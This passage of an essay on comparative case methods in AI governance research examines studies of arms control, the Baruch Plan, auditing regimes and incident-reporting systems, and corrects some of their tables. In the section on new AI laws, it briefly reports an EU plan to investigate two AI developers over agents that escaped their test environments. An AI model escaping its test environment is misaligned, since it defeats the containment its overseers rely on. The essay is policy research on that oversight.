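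Their summary table gives one or two historical examples for each consideration. The World Trade Organization (WTO) illustrates political power, because negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. The Paris Agreement on climate change illustrates the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules, because negotiators weakened it so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The table covers each case only under the consideration it illustrates, so it doesn't show whether the Paris Agreement was quick to negotiate or whether the WTO had to accept weaker rules to gain members.

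Some of the missing answers would have complicated the argument. Later in the paper, Cihon and colleagues remark that successful efforts, such as those on trade and the ozone layer, tend both to gain members and to tighten their commitments over time. A row for the ozone treaties covering all six considerations would have put this counterexample beside the Paris Agreement.

Their evidence that centralised regimes are slow has a similar weakness. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree tariff cuts of 26 per cent under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO. The round that began in 1986 took 91 months and produced cuts of 38 per cent among 125 parties. Both negotiations took place under the same agreement, so the comparison suggests that more parties and a longer agenda slow negotiations, but it does not show whether a central institution is slower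 than a patchwork.

The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty may have helped it to work, but governments agreed to them in 1987, before the WTO existed. If fear of breaking trade rules has since discouraged such measures, a designer of AI rules may find the Protocol's most promising tool harder to use.

Cihon and colleagues thought that a well-designed central body for AI governance could be beneficial, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they recommended watching whether existing bodies contradict one another, take steps to complement one another, and fill gaps without being told to. These questions are closer to structured comparison than the historical part of the paper is, because a researcher could ask them every year and tabulate the answers.

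### Precedents for new AI institutions

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, did ask a uniform set of questions, but about proposals. They listed eight things that an international body might do, such as setting safety standards or monitoring compliance, and four objectives, such as spreading useful technology or managing rivalry between states. For each of the 32 combinations they judged whether the activity would serve the objective. The answers are nine "yes", 15 "no" and eight "maybe". They then described four possible institutions under the same headings of functions, challenges and overall assessment:

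- a commission to build scientific consensus, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change
- an organisation to set standards and perhaps check compliance, like ICAO, the IAEA or the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering
- a partnership to give poorer countries access to advanced AI, like the vaccine alliance Gavi
- a joint safety research project, like the physics laboratory CERN.

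Ho and colleagues use existing organisations as precedents, citing each for the feature that the proposal would copy. They do not consistently examine how these organisations persuaded states to join or what went wrong. One precedent for the partnership is the Atomic Development Authority, which was proposed in the Baruch Plan. It was never created, so it provides no evidence of how such a body would perform.

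Ho and colleagues' comparison is more useful where they discuss several precedents together. They rank monitoring by how intrusive it is. Under the Paris Agreement, countries report on themselves, while the FATF and ICAO examine whether governments have adopted and enforced good rules. Inspections of large data centres, which some people have proposed for AI, would partly resemble IAEA safeguards. They argue that the more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get agreement. Researchers could test this claim by placing every precedent on the scale and recording how many states accepted each kind of check and how long that took.

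They also compare why countries take part. Many countries that are not full members of the FATF follow its standards because they see an advantage in it. They suggest that states could refuse AI imports from countries without a certificate, much as states refuse flights from places that ICAO has not certified. In aviation, though, individual governments impose the restrictions, so an AI organisation that copied only the audits would depend on a few large markets to impose penalties.

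Ho and colleagues say their list of institutions is incomplete and do not argue that their grouping is the best. This caution is appropriate because the 32 judgements are about what might help, and none is based on an outcome.

### Forty-four attempts at arms control

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) make the widest comparison, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. Their appendix has 44 rows, covering both obscure and famous cases, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions ban of 2008. For each they recorded the year, the rule, whether it was legally binding, the type of restriction, the motive and whether it succeeded, meaning that it restrained what states did. Nine rows list outright failures or short-lived successes, so the outcome varies, unlike in the study by Wasil and colleagues.

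Scharre and Lamberth argue that the success of arms control depends on how much states want it and how feasible it is. States weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. Feasibility depends on clear rules, on the ability to comply and to see whether others comply, and on how few countries must agree. The table has no column for any of these conditions. Scharre and Lamberth discuss them case by case in the text, where their judgment of a weapon's value could be influenced by knowing whether armies gave it up. Rating all 44 weapons on military value, using only documents from before each rule, would be a better test of the theory.

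The table has a column for legal status, so a reader can check the claim that it has little or no bearing on success. Scharre and Lamberth rate all six informal arrangements, such as the unspoken American and Soviet restraint over neutron bombs, as at least partly successful. Of the nine failures and short-lived successes, eight involved binding rules and the ninth was a submarine ban that never came into force. Informal restraint appears to do better than law, but selection bias could easily produce this pattern, because historians can find the text of a failed treaty but have no record of an informal understanding that never took hold.

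How cases are grouped also affects the results. One row combines five agreements on long-range nuclear weapons, from SALT I in 1972 to New START, and rates them as binding and successful. SALT II belongs with the informal cases, because the United States never ratified it, though both sides said they would respect it. The success rating may also need revising now that New START has ended. Scharre and Lamberth described two other treaties on missiles and missile defences as successful during the Cold War but later "collapsed", and it is unclear whether an expired treaty should be classed the same way.

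Scharre and Lamberth rate the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful, with some exceptions, because most states have not built biological weapons, but Wasil and colleagues emphasise the Soviet programme and treat the convention as a warning. A table would accommodate both judgements if it recorded the share of members in breach separately from breaches by leading powers, as the running example does.

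The two studies also seem to disagree about verification. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that arms control can succeed without formal checks, citing agreements such as the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 Geneva Protocol against the use of poison gas. Wasil and colleagues could not find these cases with their fourth question. In Scharre and Lamberth's view, states need some way to see whether others comply, and soldiers notice when an enemy uses gas. Formal inspection matters more for weapons that a state can develop in secret.

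Military AI is likely to fall into this more difficult group, because a missile guided by advanced software can look the same as an ordinary one, and a government could change the software after inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting things that outsiders can observe, such as the size of armed drones or large stocks of computer chips. The two studies therefore lead to similar advice for AI, though they draw different general lessons from history.

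### A contrast between a failed plan and a working treaty

A 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues compares only two cases, the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but their outcomes differ. As Hatz reports it, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, whereas the treaty came once both superpowers were vulnerable. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it preserves one country's lead. They think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

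The contrast makes this explanation plausible, but it fits a second one equally well. Unlike the plan, the treaty let five states keep their weapons, and governments may have accepted it mainly because it required less of the strongest among them. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need an agreement that required a great deal of powers that were already equal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a candidate, since both superpowers gave up weapons under it and admitted each other's inspectors.

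## Published comparisons of safety regulators, auditors and incident reporting

Most of the binding rules now on AI developers come from a state, a national government or the EU rather than a treaty. Several researchers have therefore studied how other industries handle a particular job, such as auditing companies or collecting accident reports. In a comparison by function, each case is one industry's way of doing that job, such as aircraft certification rather than aviation as a whole.

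Choosing a narrower unit makes answers easier to compare. "Who collects the evidence?" has a definite answer for an aircraft certificate and for a company's annual accounts, whereas for "nuclear governance" the answer differed with each possible unit. A narrower unit also exposes mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, offers limited immunity from enforcement to people who volunteer reports on aviation safety. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven aviation reporting systems separately and attributes that protection to a different one, which the space agency NASA runs for the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

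### Rebuilding a table on who audits risky industries

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, asked whether governments should audit advanced AI themselves or leave the work to private firms. They studied nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, from sectors that governments count as critical infrastructure and where companies file many patents. They scored seven conditions for each regime as high, medium or low, using publicly available proxies, such as an auditor's typical salary as a proxy for how rare the necessary skills are. They ranked the regimes by how much of the work public bodies do, from writing the audit rules to collecting and judging the evidence.

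Stein and colleagues group four of the conditions under the term "criticality": possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information involved. The table below rebuilds this part of the study from its appendix. Low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, as in the study. The total is the sum of the four scores.

| Auditing regime | Harm | Uncertainty | Cost of checking | Sensitivity | Total | Rank for public involvement |
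|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Aircraft certification | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Medical software | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Radio devices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
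| Company accounts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Advanced AI | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 6 to 12 | |

The totals follow the ranking closely. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders matched exactly, is about 0.9.

Stein and colleagues published the cut-offs for every score, but some scores don't follow them. They scored harm to outsiders by looking up a related event in the British government's National Risk Register. Medical software and online platforms have the same entry, a "limited" impact with a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent, which counts as low under the cut-offs. Online platforms score 1, but medical software scores 3. The entry for medical software also describes an accident involving dangerous goods, which has little to do with software. Changing medical software's score to 1 lowers its total to 7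 and the correlation to about 0.8.

Radio devices score 3 for sensitivity because of export rules on avionics, a reason that seems to belong in the aircraft row. Three scores for market concentration, which does not count toward the criticality total, are also inconsistent with the cut-offs. None of these slips changes the general pattern.

### From the table to advice about AI

Stein and colleagues turn the pattern into advice in three steps.

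1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is critical, the auditor must be independent of the company, which means a public body or someone a public body appoints.
2. If it is less critical, ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently. Private firms have an advantage when there are many audits to do.
3. Pick the kind of auditor whose strengths fit the first two answers.

In some tests, experts examine a model's internal workings and try to make it help with a biological weapon. These tests are not standardised and take a lot of skilled labour, and somebody could learn from the results how to misuse the model. Under the first step, a public body or its appointees should therefore run them. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, need only ordinary access to the model and reveal little secret information. Private auditors can run benchmarks under public supervision,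 and Stein and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for most audits of a company's management and security.

The nine regimes support the link between critical risks and public auditors, but they are not evidence that AI's risks are critical. On the study's scores, advanced AI could total 6, the same as company accounts, or 12, more than nuclear cybersecurity. Stein and colleagues accept that this is unsettled and address their advice to policymakers who share their view of the risks.

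They also estimated how many auditors a government would need for AI by dividing each industry's auditing staff by its revenue, then multiplying by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry at the time. Aviation had 1,822 staff and $63 billion in revenue, which gives about 720 auditors for AI. Medical devices had 1,207 staff and $185 billion in revenue, which gives about 160. Nuclear cybersecurity had 36 staff and an estimated $0.36 billion in revenue. That gives 100 staff per billion dollars and 2,500 auditors for AI, but the study reported 67 per billion and a range of 1,250 to 2,000 auditors.

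Stein and colleagues' headline figure of "hundreds" of staff is therefore a fair summary of two of these three cases. They call their estimates rough and warn that an industry's size need not match its demand for audits. AI's growth since then supports that warning. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in one quarter. At that rate, the aviation ratio would imply nearly 2,000 auditors for one company, however few models it released.

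### What the audit table leaves out

Stein and colleagues say they did not measure whether the audits worked. They assumed, following the economist Claude Ménard, that a regime is effective when the type of auditor suits the conditions. Their table therefore shows what governments usually do, and is a good guide to what they should do only if they usually choose well.

Credit ratings are a reason to doubt the correlation. Companies that issue securities generally pay the agencies that rate them, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave their highest grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Stein and colleagues scored the potential harm as low because the event they looked up was a technical failure at a retail bank. If credit ratings score 3 for harm, their total rises to 8, although public bodies are less involved in credit ratings than in any other regime. Together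 with the correction for medical software, this cuts the correlation to about 0.5. With nine cases, chance alone would often produce a correlation of that size.

Aircraft certification has the opposite problem, since its high rank doesn't show how much of the work the FAA had delegated. Boeing employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX for the agency. After two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Congress tightened the FAA's control over such delegation. The answer to "Who judges the evidence?" could be "the FAA" both before and after that change.

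Accidents and scandals also explain why some regimes exist. Congress set up a public board to inspect company auditors in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor was found to have shredded documents. Stein and colleagues include a short history of each regime in their appendix and acknowledge that politics shaped the regimes, but none of their seven conditions covers politics. They could have added a standard question, such as "Which failure led to the present division of work, and what changed afterwards?" The answers would have put Enron, the rating agencies and the 737 MAX in one column, so readers could have seen how often a regime became more public only after private checking had failed.

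### Seven questions about incident reporting

Wei and Heim adapted their method partly from Stein and colleagues. They began with 22 safety-critical industries and kept nine: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. To qualify, an industry needed well-documented reporting systems that took reports from at least two kinds of people or organisations. Their seven design dimensions amount to these questions:

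- Is the system meant to help people learn from failures, or to hold somebody responsible?
- Who reports, and to whom?
- Does it cover safety, security or violations of rights?
- Does it cover only actual harm, or also near misses and hazards?
- Is reporting compulsory?
- Who knows the reporter's identity?
- What happens after a report?

The classification covers 28 systems from seven of the nine industries. Wei and Heim left out healthcare and workplace safety because reporting there is too scattered among hospitals and employers. They cite the table for the claim that eight of the nine industries have reporting systems other than independent databases, which private organisations run, but the table shows this for only five. Its single entry for cybersecurity is a set of voluntary information-sharing groups, although Wei and Heim report elsewhere that 22 federal agencies had at least 45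 reporting requirements for cyber incidents. The claim may well be true, but the evidence for it is outside the table.

One of the main findings of these comparisons is that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. NASA's aviation reporting system avoids this conflict because NASA does not regulate airlines and removes names from the reports, and the FAA, with some exceptions, cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s.

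The Federal Railroad Administration copied this arrangement and also asked NASA to run it. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. The aviation and rail systems match on purpose, type of reporter and what follows a report, so they are a most similar pair with different outcomes, and the seven questions cannot explain the difference. Wei and Heim point instead to how the FAA involved airlines and unions from the start and built a close working relationship over decades. They doubt that AI would develop as aviation did, because AI developers compete fiercely, share little about their models and have almost no unions.

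Wei and Heim cite some direct evidence on the effects of compulsory reporting. Kesari found in 2023 that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 per cent where firms had to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and firms there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. The table of 28 systems contains no such before-and-after evidence on a single design choice. The finding supports Wei and Heim's advice to define precisely what companies must report.

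Incident reports also need investigation. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) contrasts aviation databases, which contain the findings of specialist investigators, with AI incident databases, which have no such investigators. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an investigative board for significant AI incidents, and warns that healthcare reporting became fragmented and inconsistent because it had no common framework. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, also take healthcare and transport as models. They reason that many AI risks depend on context and appear only once people are using the technology. A reporting system can catch those risks, but a test before release may not.

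### Whole regulators and whole industries

Some comparisons of domestic rules use much broader cases. *When Code Isn't Law*, a 2025 article by Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell that Hatz includes in her review, argues that AI policy should adapt the expert agency model, which has succeeded in aviation and nuclear power. An inspector can compare an aircraft part with its design, but a neural network's behaviour emerges from training and has no blueprint. The article recommends a single licensing authority, compulsory disclosures about training, and support for research into provably safe AI systems.

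The difference they identify would make a good standard question: "Can a regulator check the product against a written specification?" The answer is yes for both aviation and nuclear power, so comparing AI with those two alone makes it look unprecedented. Including medicines would weaken that impression. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970 based on trials, and scientists still debate how it works. Regulators can therefore sometimes do without a specification if they can test a product's behaviour thoroughly, although a drug meets far fewer kinds of situation than a general-purpose AI model does.

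Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, studied how to make rules and technical systems from different places work together. They put the same four headings to each case:

- the history behind the need for common rules or systems
- the regulatory, industrial and geopolitical climate
- the points at which somebody intervened
- how those interventions played out.

The four cases are NanoDefine, a European project on identifying nanomaterials; INSPIRE, a 2007 EU directive that requires governments to share environmental map data; telecommunications from the telegraph to Edward Snowden's surveillance revelations; and the architecture of the web. The lessons are to design adaptable rules, agree on definitions and measurements early, build trust through verification, and bring technical experts and regulators together.

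The headings put every case in the same order, but they are too broad to produce comparable answers. "How those interventions played out" has no scoring rule, so going "well" could mean wide adoption in one chapter and fewer trade barriers in another. The cases also range from a research project of a few years to more than a century of an industry's history, which is long enough for a researcher to find an example of almost any lesson. The nanomaterials case best fits the lesson about early definitions. A sharper question would be "How many years passed between the first binding rule and an agreed way to measure compliance with it?" This question applies to all four cases, and the answers could turn out to be unrelated to success.

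### What the new AI laws make it possible to check

In July 2025, Wei and Heim found compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI only in China and the EU. By November, the conference version of their study (Wei and Heim, 2026) had added California and South Korea. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) still described the EU as the only jurisdiction with such a duty as of May 2026. That description leaves out California, whose law plainly requires companies to report safety incidents, though China could be excluded because its rule is about illegal content.

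That law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours starting in January 2027, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. The EU requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. These rules differ along Wei and Heim's dimensions. California's reports go to the state's emergency services office, which does not regulate AI companies, while New York's go to the department that supervises banks and insurers. If those reporting incidents trust non-regulators more, California's reports should be more candid.

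The comparison is less reliable than it looks because the same few companies report to both states. A lawyer who has prepared a report for New York in three days will probably send much the same text to California. Comparing 2026, when only California's rule applied, with 2027 will give better evidence, although the models will also have changed by then.

Wei and Heim's warning about vague definitions already has a test case. In December 2026 Reuters relayed a report that the European Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over the agents that had escaped their test environments. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the EU law does not cover such tests because it exempts research. Wei and Heim had noted that an AI system can cause an incident during training or testing, before release. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists the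 proper scope of compulsory reporting as unresolved.

Audit requirements will test Stein and colleagues' advice. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself since August 2026. Researchers could ask the same questions of both arrangements: who chose the auditor, who paid, how much of the model's internals the auditor could examine, and whether the audit found a serious problem that the developer had not disclosed. Answers to the last question would provide the outcome data missing for the nine regimes.

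Access to information may matter as much as who does the auditing. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing that evidence could speed up other developers. Stein and colleagues had predicted that sensitive information would favour public auditors, who can hold security clearances. An Illinois auditor may face the same redactions.

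Incident counts will be a poor measure of how well any of these laws works. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that a rising total may mean that AI has become more harmful or only that more people use it. Companies may also have become more willing to report. California's emergency services office must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Before the first one appears, researchers could decide how to convert its totals into rates, such as incidents per million users, and which kinds of incident are serious enough that a company could hardly hide them.

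## What the method gains and loses against narrative case studies

A shared list of questions would have improved most of the published comparisons, yet some of the best historical work on technology governance does not use one. A narrative case study follows one case mainly in order of time, and the writer decides how much space each event deserves. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) takes this approach to the early attempts to control atomic energy. Its main episode, the Baruch Plan, is a hard test for the eight standard questions. The running example excluded the plan because it never took effect, so no state ever had to follow its rules.

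### The Baruch Plan in order of time

In 1944, before any atomic bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on joint control. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They proposed sharing the basic science and setting up international inspections. Little came of either proposal until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima made the project public.

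For some months afterwards, officials worked on plans that would have seemed absurd a year earlier. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had argued in July 1945 that Soviet political reform should be a condition of cooperation. In September, just before he retired, he urged the cabinet to offer Moscow a pact without that condition. Stalin agreed in December to a UN commission on atomic energy. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal then asked consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for a detailed plan, which they finished in March 1946. The consultants thought inspections alone would not be enough. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, with the plants spread among countries so that no country would gain too much if the system collapsed.

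By then the mood had changed. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February, and the diplomat George Kennan sent Washington a long telegram from Moscow arguing against cooperation. In March the Soviet Union missed a deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran, and President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the UN. Baruch rewrote the plan so that private companies would keep much of the mining and refining, and violators would face swift punishment that no state could veto. The process would begin with a survey of uranium and other resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

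Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. According to Williams (2005), he told the commission that it had "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed destroying all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and keeping the veto. Talks lasted until December, when ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Both superpowers continued their weapons programmes throughout the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

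### The same episode in eight answers

The table gives the standard answers for the plan as Baruch presented it.

| Question | Answer for the Baruch Plan | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who could develop the technology, and who joined? | The United States had the bomb, and Britain and the Soviet Union were working on one; nobody joined | High |
| 2. Who wrote the rules, and who could block them? | Baruch and his advisers, revising the Acheson-Lilienthal plan; the Soviet Union could block them | High |
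| 3. What checks did the rules provide, and who carried them out? | Routine visits by an international authority that would also run dangerous plants; nobody | High |
| 4. Who found out about a breach, and how long after? | Not applicable | |
| 5. What did a party gain by joining and lose by staying out? | Peaceful technology and, eventually, the end of the American monopoly; outsiders lost nothing at the time | Medium |
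| 6. What could a party gain by cheating, and what followed when one was caught? | The bomb; the plan threatened punishment, but nobody was ever in a position to apply it | Medium |
| 7. Did parties keep the rules? | Not applicable | |
| 8. What would probably have happened without the arrangement? | Much the same | High |

The questions fit this case poorly. Two have no answer, and the second halves of questions 3 and 6 are unanswered. The answer to question 8 is the most confident judgement in the table, but it is trivial because a plan that never took effect cannot have restrained anyone through its rules. A historian would rather know what would have happened if the Soviet Union had accepted the plan.

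Researchers could reasonably change the questions instead of dropping the case. If question 7 became "Did states accept the rules, and did those that accepted keep them?", they could include failed proposals in the class. That would reduce the selection bias from studying only arrangements that got started.

### What the answers leave out

None of the eight questions covers the order in which each side had to make concessions. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained in 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium reserves and the secrecy of its research, and that the plan required it to show both at once. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have taken the information and then walked away. Stalin objected both to inspectors and to the timing of the inspections, and negotiators could have changed the timing. The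 table records "routine visits" and a Soviet refusal, so a reader might notice only the first objection.

The answers also treat each government as a single actor. From November 1945, Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, so few people could check his reasoning. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard had expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing their case. Military planners were no better informed. In January 1946, when the United States had only a handful of bombs, they drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196, counting reserves. Such overconfidence made concessions look less urgent.

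Accounts also differ on whether the offer was sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the drafters of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan believed in it. Truman was interested in early 1946 but had lost interest by midyear. Most historians they cite think Baruch was weakly committed at best, and one, Shane Maddock, calls his version an "obvious propaganda ploy". Baruch may also have wanted to protect private industry, limit the risk to the United States if the Soviets cheated, or avoid being a mere "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. By contrast, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, published as Washington prepared for a second round of arms talks with Moscow, describes "an early, serious attempt" at control. Soviet sincerity is no easier to establish. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

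Last, the table leaves out the period, less than a year long, when people in power took radical ideas seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute it to fear of the bomb, revulsion after the war, a general willingness to found new international bodies, and a vigorous campaign by scientists. Public opinion during those months was contradictory. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have it anyway. Anyone preparing proposals for a future crisis would want to know how such an opening arises and how fast it closes, which the table's "nobody joined" does not show.

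### What the answers bring out

One advantage of the table is that it exposes gaps in the evidence that are easy to miss in a narrative. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have written far less about Soviet policy than about American policy, and their account reflects this. They devote many pages to rivalries in Washington but few to what Soviet officials thought they would gain or lose by joining, which is half of question 5. They also say little about why nine governments besides the United States voted for the plan.

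Having to date every entry also exposes mistakes. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman briefly considered a preventive strike in 1953, after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test. Truman left office that January, and the test took place in August, when Eisenhower was president.

The table also shows that the Baruch Plan, like nuclear safeguards before 1992, combined routine visits with little or no disadvantage for states that stayed out. The Soviet Union stayed out. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the plan or have its atomic plants bombed, but the American government never adopted the idea. The case therefore supports the tentative conclusion that the disadvantage of staying out matters, although it is evidence only about joining, not compliance.

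Cases can share a feature because one inherited it from another. Rosenthal and Stern, in an extract reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, trace the IAEA's early-warning inspections back to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Los Alamos National Laboratory also describes nuclear safeguards as part of the Baruch Plan's legacy. A researcher who added the Baruch Plan as a fifth or sixth case could not treat it as independent of the IAEA.

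Comparing cases in a table also makes it harder to settle for a convenient story. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, attributes the plan's failure to countries' unwillingness to give up sovereignty. That is plausible for 1946, but nearly every state later let in IAEA inspectors or ICAO auditors, so the explanation is incomplete without an account of what overcame the same unwillingness there. The standard answers suggest one possible reason, that governments had something to lose by refusing. The table is less useful for checking Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), which concludes that people can negotiate in the best of faith and still fail, because only the narrative includes evidence about the negotiators' sincerity.

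### What depth in one field can find

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) covers the years just before the Baruch Plan and describes the wartime bomb programmes of the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. Ord breaks the task into parts, from discovering fission to designing the explosive charges, and marks which were alternatives and which were indispensable. He then rates the difficulty of each part, based partly on how many countries failed at it.

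This level of detail reveals causes that nobody would think to put on a general list. To make plutonium, a country needs a reactor, and a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material such as graphite or heavy water to slow down its neutrons. British and German scientists both measured graphite wrongly and rejected it. The Americans told the British about their mistake, but the Germans never discovered theirs, so they depended on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Soviet scientists measured graphite correctly but assumed that the uranium had to be spread evenly through it, which does not work without enriched fuel. They learned otherwise from spies in 1943. Ord concludes that teams should recheck the assumptions that lead them to abandon an option.

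Ord also finds that individuals mattered. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Washington in 1941, and Lyman Briggs, who ran the American programme, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and helped to persuade the Americans to commit. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years of full commitment as in the previous three. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb before the end of the war without British help.

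In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it could not, but wartime secrecy prevented any outside review. Ord compares this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when American scientists left an important reaction out of their calculations and the bomb exploded with three times the expected force. He argues that a separate team should have repeated the 1942 work. "Who outside the project checked its safety calculations?" would be a good standard question for technologies that can cause accidents, and it took a close reading of one history to suggest it.

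Ord warns readers not to "over fit" to this case, and suggests the space race, wartime radar and the sequencing of the human genome as other cases. His study partly avoids the limits of a single case because it compares five programmes, which had different results, on the same steps.

A broad answer category can hide important differences. In the running example, the answer on IAEA checks is "routine visits" for both 1975 and 2025. But Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* distinguishes the older safeguards from the stronger version under the Additional Protocol. The older safeguards concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret facilities, including Iraq's. The Additional Protocol makes it much easier to investigate suspicious sites.

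Baker examined checks on the spread of nuclear weapons, on American and Russian arsenals, and on nuclear tests, and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system of each kind. That record is encouraging, but it rests on at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and successful cheating would not appear in it. He also found that each strong system had grown out of a weaker one. The superpowers, for example, accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete verification system for AI that governments can extend quickly. Two identical entries in an answer table would not have suggested this advice. Splitting "routine visits" into visits to declared sites and visits to any suspicious site would fix the category.

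### Historians' accounts are not neutral data

Both forms depend on historians. The political scientist Ian Lustick, whose warning against narrow reading George and Bennett cite, argued in 1996 that historians select and arrange evidence according to their own ideas of how politics works. A political scientist who takes facts from their books therefore takes some of those ideas as well.

Ord disagrees with Zaidi and Dafoe partly because they rely on different historians. Ord, following Richard Rhodes, writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt in 1944 that the Soviet Union should be brought in, and that Churchill then blocked the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe, following Finn Aaserud, write that Bohr left his meeting believing he had made an impression, but had mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Their dates also make Ord's sequence hard to accept, because Bohr saw Churchill in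 May, before he wrote his memorandum for Roosevelt in July. In September Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note that rejected the idea of telling the world about the project and called for steps to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians. On this point Zaidi and Dafoe's version looks stronger.

The two studies also differ on the Smyth Report, the official account of the bomb project that the American government published in August 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe consider it especially helpful to Soviet scientists, while Ord says it was of little use to them because their spies had already supplied much of the information. A researcher who had read only one of these studies could enter "high" in a comparison table for how much openness sped up the spread of the bomb, without knowing of the dispute.

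Lustick's problem is worse in a table than in a narrative, because a single cell doesn't show which historian the researcher relied on or what the alternatives were. But it is easier to address in a table, because the researcher can require two historians of different schools for every answer. Lustick also recommended that political scientists state which school they follow, and they can do this in the evidence file for each answer.

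### How much loss is acceptable

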